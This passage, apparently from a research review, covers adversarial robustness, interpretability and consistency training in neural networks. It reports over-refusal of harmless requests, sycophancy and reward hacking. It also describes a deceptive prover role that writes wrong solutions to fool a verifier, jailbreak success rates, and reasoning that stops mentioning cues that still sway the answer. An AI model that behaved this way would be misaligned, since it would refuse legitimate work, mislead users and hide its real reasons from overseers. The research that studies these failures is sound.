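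The properties don't exclude one another either. A three-line program that prints the larger of two numbers is robust, interpretable and explainable if its code is visible. The properties may still conflict on a particular task. The trade-off is necessary if every model that gains one property must lose some of another. If any method avoids the loss, the loss was a side effect of the other methods.

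### Image classifiers with readable gradients

The idea that robustness and interpretability support each other comes largely from work on images. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial training searches for the most damaging small change δ to each training image, then adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce its error on the altered image:

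min<sub>θ</sub> E[max<sub>δ</sub> L(x + δ, y; θ)],

where L measures the error and E is the average over training images.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted how much a small change to each pixel would affect a classifier's error. For ordinary classifiers, the plots looked like noise. For adversarially trained ones, the plots showed edges and other details that people recognise. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that because people ignore tiny changes to pixels, a model that learns to ignore them too has to rely on features closer to the ones people use. They called these experiments exploratory.

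*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) also found readable gradients in classifiers made robust by a different method, randomized smoothing, which combines predictions over many noisy copies of an image. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) tested the reverse and found that training classifiers to have gradients that match human perception made them more robust.

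But more robust models don't always have more readable gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) reports that readability peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then declined. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) states that claims about robust image models matching human vision rest mostly on visualisations. A readable gradient shows only which pixels matter, so it comes closer to explaining one prediction than to revealing the model's mechanism. The link between robustness and readable gradients also doesn't carry over directly to language models, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts.

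Tsipras and colleagues also proved that robustness can have an unavoidable cost. In their constructed task, one feature agrees with the correct label with probability p, which they set at 95 per cent for illustration. Many other features are each only weakly related to the label, but their average predicts it more than 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature slightly can reverse the weak ones but not the strong one. A classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ then has an accuracy under attack of at most

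pδ / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on ordinary data can be at most 19 per cent accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95 per cent accurate in both settings. No training method could avoid this trade-off, but it applies to robustness and ordinary accuracy, and it depends on the task and on what the attacker can do.

### Overlapping features

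Robustness and interpretability may often go together because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Suppose that raising any one of 50 unrelated features by 0.1 also raises a model's "refuse" feature by 0.01. One such change would have little effect, but an attacker who made all 50 changes would raise "refuse" by 0.5. This overlap also makes individual neurons hard to interpret, so reducing it might improve both properties.

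In toy models, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) shows that changing the amount of superposition changes robustness, and that changing robustness changes superposition. In a larger image network, it shows only that robustness affects superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop features that small input changes can easily disrupt, leaving fewer to represent in superposition.

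Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found exceptions. They calculate each feature's share of the total activity in a sparse autoencoder, then estimate the number of features in effective use as

F = e<sup>H</sup>, where H is the entropy of those shares, with natural logarithms.

F, the effective number of features, is 4 when four features are equally active. If one accounts for 70 per cent of the activity and the other three for 10 per cent each, F falls to about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In image networks, adversarial training reduced superposition when the task was harder or the network smaller. When the network had plenty of capacity for a simple task, adversarial training increased superposition and still made the network more robust, so reducing superposition can't be the only way that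 adversarial training works.

For language models, the evidence is thinner. *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary features with features that each respond mainly to one concept, mostly in experiments on images. A simple classifier trained on correctly labelled pictures was 66.8 per cent accurate with ordinary features and 66.2 per cent accurate with single-concept features from a sparse autoencoder. When 90 per cent of the labels were wrong, the scores were 34.4 and 45.9 per cent. In a toy calculation with two features, the one that mixed concepts separated the classes better when the labels were correct, but the single-concept feature did better once at least a quarter of the labels were wrong.

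In their language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, which already had safety training, using either ordinary add-on weights or a version that encouraged sparse activity. After fine-tuning on a sentiment task, the average harm score of the model's responses rose from 4.83 to 7.90 with the ordinary method and fell to 3.53 with the sparse one. On an instruction-following dataset, the two methods had similar scores, at 6.12 and 6.04. The researchers measured how many activations in the add-on were zero, which doesn't establish that each feature had one meaning. They tested whether fine-tuning eroded the model's safety training, so the result doesn't show that sparse models cope better with reworded prompts.

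### Does adversarial training make a language model easier to trace?

Elimadi (2026) tested this more directly in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. Elimadi took identical copies of GPT-2 small and continued training one normally and the others adversarially, all on the same billion tokens. The attacks changed the tokens' embeddings but not the words. They raised prediction error by 1.64 in the standard model and by 0.36 in the most robust one. Both models still chose the right name in the Mary and John task more than 99 per cent of the time.

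A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65 per cent less error than the standard model's. On the names task, 1,196 of the autoencoder's features were active at the relevant positions for the robust model, compared with 1,612 for the standard model. Both results might be signs of a simpler mechanism. To check, Elimadi counted how many of the model's 32,491 connections a circuit needed to recover a given share of the preference for the right name.

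| Share recovered | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust model had the smaller circuit only when the circuit had to recover nearly all of the behaviour. The counts come from a coarse grid, so the ratios are approximate. But the other robust models that passed Elimadi's checks also had smaller circuits at 90 and 95 per cent, and the result held after training on a second collection of text. Elimadi treats anything below 85 per cent as too incomplete to count as a circuit. The threshold is reasonable but still a choice, and the percentages can also depend on how researchers switch off the rest of the model.

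These results support a link between robustness and circuit size in one small model. They don't show that anyone understood the robust model better, since 2,000 connections are still too many for a person to follow easily. They also don't show that it handled typos or paraphrases better, because the attacks didn't change any words. The training also worsened performance on a second task, in which the model completes a date range with a later year. The probability it gave to valid years minus the probability it gave to invalid ones fell from 0.671 to 0.442, and the fall was larger in the more robust models.

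### Self-repair and misleading interventions

Redundancy might make a language model more robust, but it makes the model's mechanism harder to study. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed single attention layers from a language model as it recalled facts, and found that a later attention layer often compensated. They called this the Hydra effect. It appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for the backups.

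Suppose the score for the right answer is 10, and one attention head contributes 4 of it. When a researcher removes the head, later parts of the model respond by adding 3, so the score falls only to 9. The ablation makes the head's direct contribution look like 1 instead of 4. If the later parts had added 4, the head would have seemed irrelevant.

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda studied this self-repair in several families of models by removing individual attention heads on a broad range of text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from prompt to prompt. It sometimes overshot, leaving the answer with a higher score than before the removal.

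Some of the self-repair came from normalisation, the step that rescales the activations before the model scores possible tokens. In a simplified case, two parts of the model contribute 3 and 4 in perpendicular directions, giving a total length of 5. Dividing by that length scales the second contribution to 0.8. If someone removes the first part, the length falls to 4 and the second contribution becomes 1, an increase of 25 per cent, although the second part's output hasn't changed. Self-repair therefore doesn't always mean that the model has learned a backup.

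Self-repair keeps the output stable when part of the model is missing, whereas robustness concerns changes to the input. A backup could help if a typo disrupts one path and leaves another intact, but removing attention heads doesn't test this.

A mechanism with redundant parts can still be understood, just as an engineer can study both copies of a duplicated circuit. Ablations can mislead when researchers remove only one part at a time. Researchers can also measure a part's direct contribution separately or remove its likely backups along with it. Elimadi used the second approach on sets of 10 to 14 components, and small partial circuits still recovered more of the standard model's behaviour than of the robust model's. Checking combinations takes much longer than checking single parts, because 100 parts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

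### The cost of reasoning that people can check

Training a model to write reasoning that others can check may make it less accurate. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its written solutions harder to follow.

Their alternative was a prover-verifier game, in which a small model, the verifier, learns to judge whether a solution is correct. A larger model learns to play an honest role, writing correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a deceptive role, writing wrong solutions that fool it. Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at checking the honest solutions, though worse at spotting errors in the deceptive ones. But the honest solutions were correct less often than those of a model trained only to get the right answer,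 a loss researchers call the legibility tax.

Making solutions easier to check doesn't appear to require a loss of accuracy. A developer could leave the accurate model unchanged and train a second model to rewrite its solutions more clearly, which would keep the final answers as accurate as before. Some correct solutions might be hard to rewrite, and the new text, though valid, might not describe how the first model reached its answer. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but the rewritten solution could be as unfaithful as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1.

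### Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Sycophancy and many jailbreaks are failures of invariance, so some researchers train the missing invariance into the model. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of doing this. Both use a clean prompt and a version with an irrelevant cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer. In the first method, the model answers the clean prompt and then learns to give the same answer to the version with the cue. In the second, it learns to produce similar activations for both prompts, by reducing

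‖h(with cue) − h(clean)‖<sup>2</sup>,

averaged over the layers and the tokens that both prompts end with.

The second method came from an activation-patching experiment. When Irpan and colleagues copied all the activations from the clean prompt into the run with the cue, Gemma 2 2B avoided the user's wrong answer 86 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent. Training with either method reduced sycophancy about equally. The methods differed more on jailbreaks, as these percentages for Gemini 2.5 Flash show.

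| What the training matched | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| Outputs | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| Both | 6.6 | 75.7 |

Matching outputs stopped far more jailbreaks, but the model also refused more harmless requests. The size of this increase is uncertain because the test used only 191 harmless requests, which were designed to resemble harmful ones. A model that refuses them has become too invariant, since it treats harmless requests like harmful ones. Irpan and colleagues found that some training settings caused fewer of these refusals, and they expect that adding examples of harmless requests would help.

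They also found that the two methods have different effects inside a model. Training Gemma 3 4B to match outputs on the sycophancy task moved its activations for the two prompts further apart. Training it to match activations barely reduced the error that output training targets. A model's answers can therefore become more alike even as its internal processing diverges, so invariant behaviour is weak evidence of an invariant mechanism.

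Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, trace some of the side effects to the use of fixed example answers. In their method, the model writes its own response to the prompt with the cue, and a frozen copy, given only the prompt without the cue, scores each token. Training then makes the model less likely to write tokens to which the copy assigns low probability. On average, the models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4 per cent of the time before training, 11.2 per cent after training on fixed answers and 8.1 per cent with the new method. In one case, training on fixed answers lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark by 28 points. The new method largely avoided such losses, so invariance does not require them.

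### Training on many wordings

Robustness to ordinary rewording has proved harder to train. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared several training methods in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, using four open models with up to about 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 48 datasets, with several prompt templates for each, and tested them on 11 datasets from unfamiliar tasks. Most methods did better than training on a single template, but performance still differed by 40 to 57 per cent between the best and worst templates.

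The simplest approach, using only one template in each batch of training examples, was among the most reliable. It raised the worst-template score of Llama 3.2 1B from 0.210 to 0.363, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer. Putting every template for an example into the same batch produced a smaller gap between templates, which would look like progress if only consistency were measured, but it did so mainly by lowering the best scores.

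A penalty for inconsistency can encourage the same mistake, even when a developer combines it with the ordinary training objective, as Pres and colleagues recommend. Suppose the combined score is a model's accuracy minus λ times its rate of inconsistent answers, where λ is the penalty's weight. A model that is 90 per cent accurate and inconsistent on 10 per cent of pairs scores 0.9 − 0.1λ. The program that always answers "yes" scores 0.5, which is higher whenever λ is above 4.

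More elaborate methods mostly did no better in Sadrieh and Štefánik's tests. One trains the model to produce similar activations for prompts that mean the same and different activations for prompts that don't. It succeeded when the researchers measured activations at the answer, where the training had applied it, but nearly all of the advantage disappeared at the end of the prompt, before the model had seen the answer. Making a model's internals more orderly during training therefore doesn't ensure that they stay orderly when someone uses it.

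The difficulty arises partly because different wordings can push the same weight in opposite directions, which happened for 57 to 64 per cent of the model's weights. In a related thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) resolves these conflicts before each update. If three wordings call for changes of +3, +2 and −4 to a weight, their average is only about 0.33. One of the new methods averages only the changes with the dominant sign, here positive, which gives 2.5. In models that Sadrieh trained in full, such methods nearly halved the variation between wordings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. Some of the apparent conflict between consistency and accuracy therefore comes from how training combines the updates.

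### When consistency makes sycophancy worse

A model can also come to show a fault more consistently. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to create 108 versions, each with one of four deliberate faults, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The training reduced sycophancy in only 25 per cent of 174 runs, but it reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 63 per cent of runs. The activation-matching method that Irpan and colleagues had used cut reward hacking by an average of 55.2 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 18.8.

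Training a model to agree with itself moves it towards what it already tends to do. Suppose a model flatters the user in 80 per cent of its responses, and a developer draws three independent responses and trains the model on whichever behaviour is in the majority. About 90 per cent of the training examples would then contain flattery. If the model flattered the user in only 30 per cent of its responses, about 22 per cent of the training examples would contain it.

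The experiments support only part of this explanation. Africa and Mani found that training the model on its own text usually mattered more than choosing among responses. This training alone reduced reward hacking but barely changed sycophancy, so choosing or revising responses may explain why sycophancy grew. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is easier to disrupt because it takes many forms, while sycophantic responses follow a regular pattern of praise and agreement.

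The result doesn't contradict Irpan and colleagues, who started with models that usually answered clean prompts properly. Africa and Mani first made their models sycophantic, so the answers used for training were often sycophantic. The effect also depended on the starting model, with sycophancy rising by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without earlier instruction training and falling by 0.2 points in those with it. The amplification is a side effect of learning from bad examples, and a developer may be able to avoid it by correcting the fault first.

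### When training hides the cue

Consistency training can also make a model's explanations less faithful. A model that learns to reproduce its whole response to the clean prompt learns not to mention the cue, because that response was written without it. Sometimes the cue still changes the answer, but the written reasoning no longer mentions it.

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. They looked only at questions where adding a cue had switched the model to the suggested answer. After training on whole responses, both models mentioned the cue much less often, including for kinds of cue that the training hadn't used.

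Their alternative matches only how often the model chooses the suggested answer. Let p be that rate with the cue and p<sub>0</sub> the rate without it. Each response to the prompt with the cue earns a reward of

−(p − p<sub>0</sub>)(T − p),

where T is 1 if the response chooses the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 0.40 and p<sub>0</sub> is 0.05, a response that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns −0.35 × −0.40 = 0.14. The reward is the same whether or not the reasoning mentions the cue.

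Rewarding only the final answer reduced switching to the suggested answer on new kinds of cue as much as whole-response training did for Llama, and more for gpt-oss. Neither model became significantly less likely to mention those cues. The conflict between resisting a cue and reporting it is therefore mostly a side effect of training on whole responses. But gpt-oss did mention the cue used in training less often, so this method doesn't fully protect the reasoning. It also needs more computing power per training question, because the model writes 128 responses to each version of the question.
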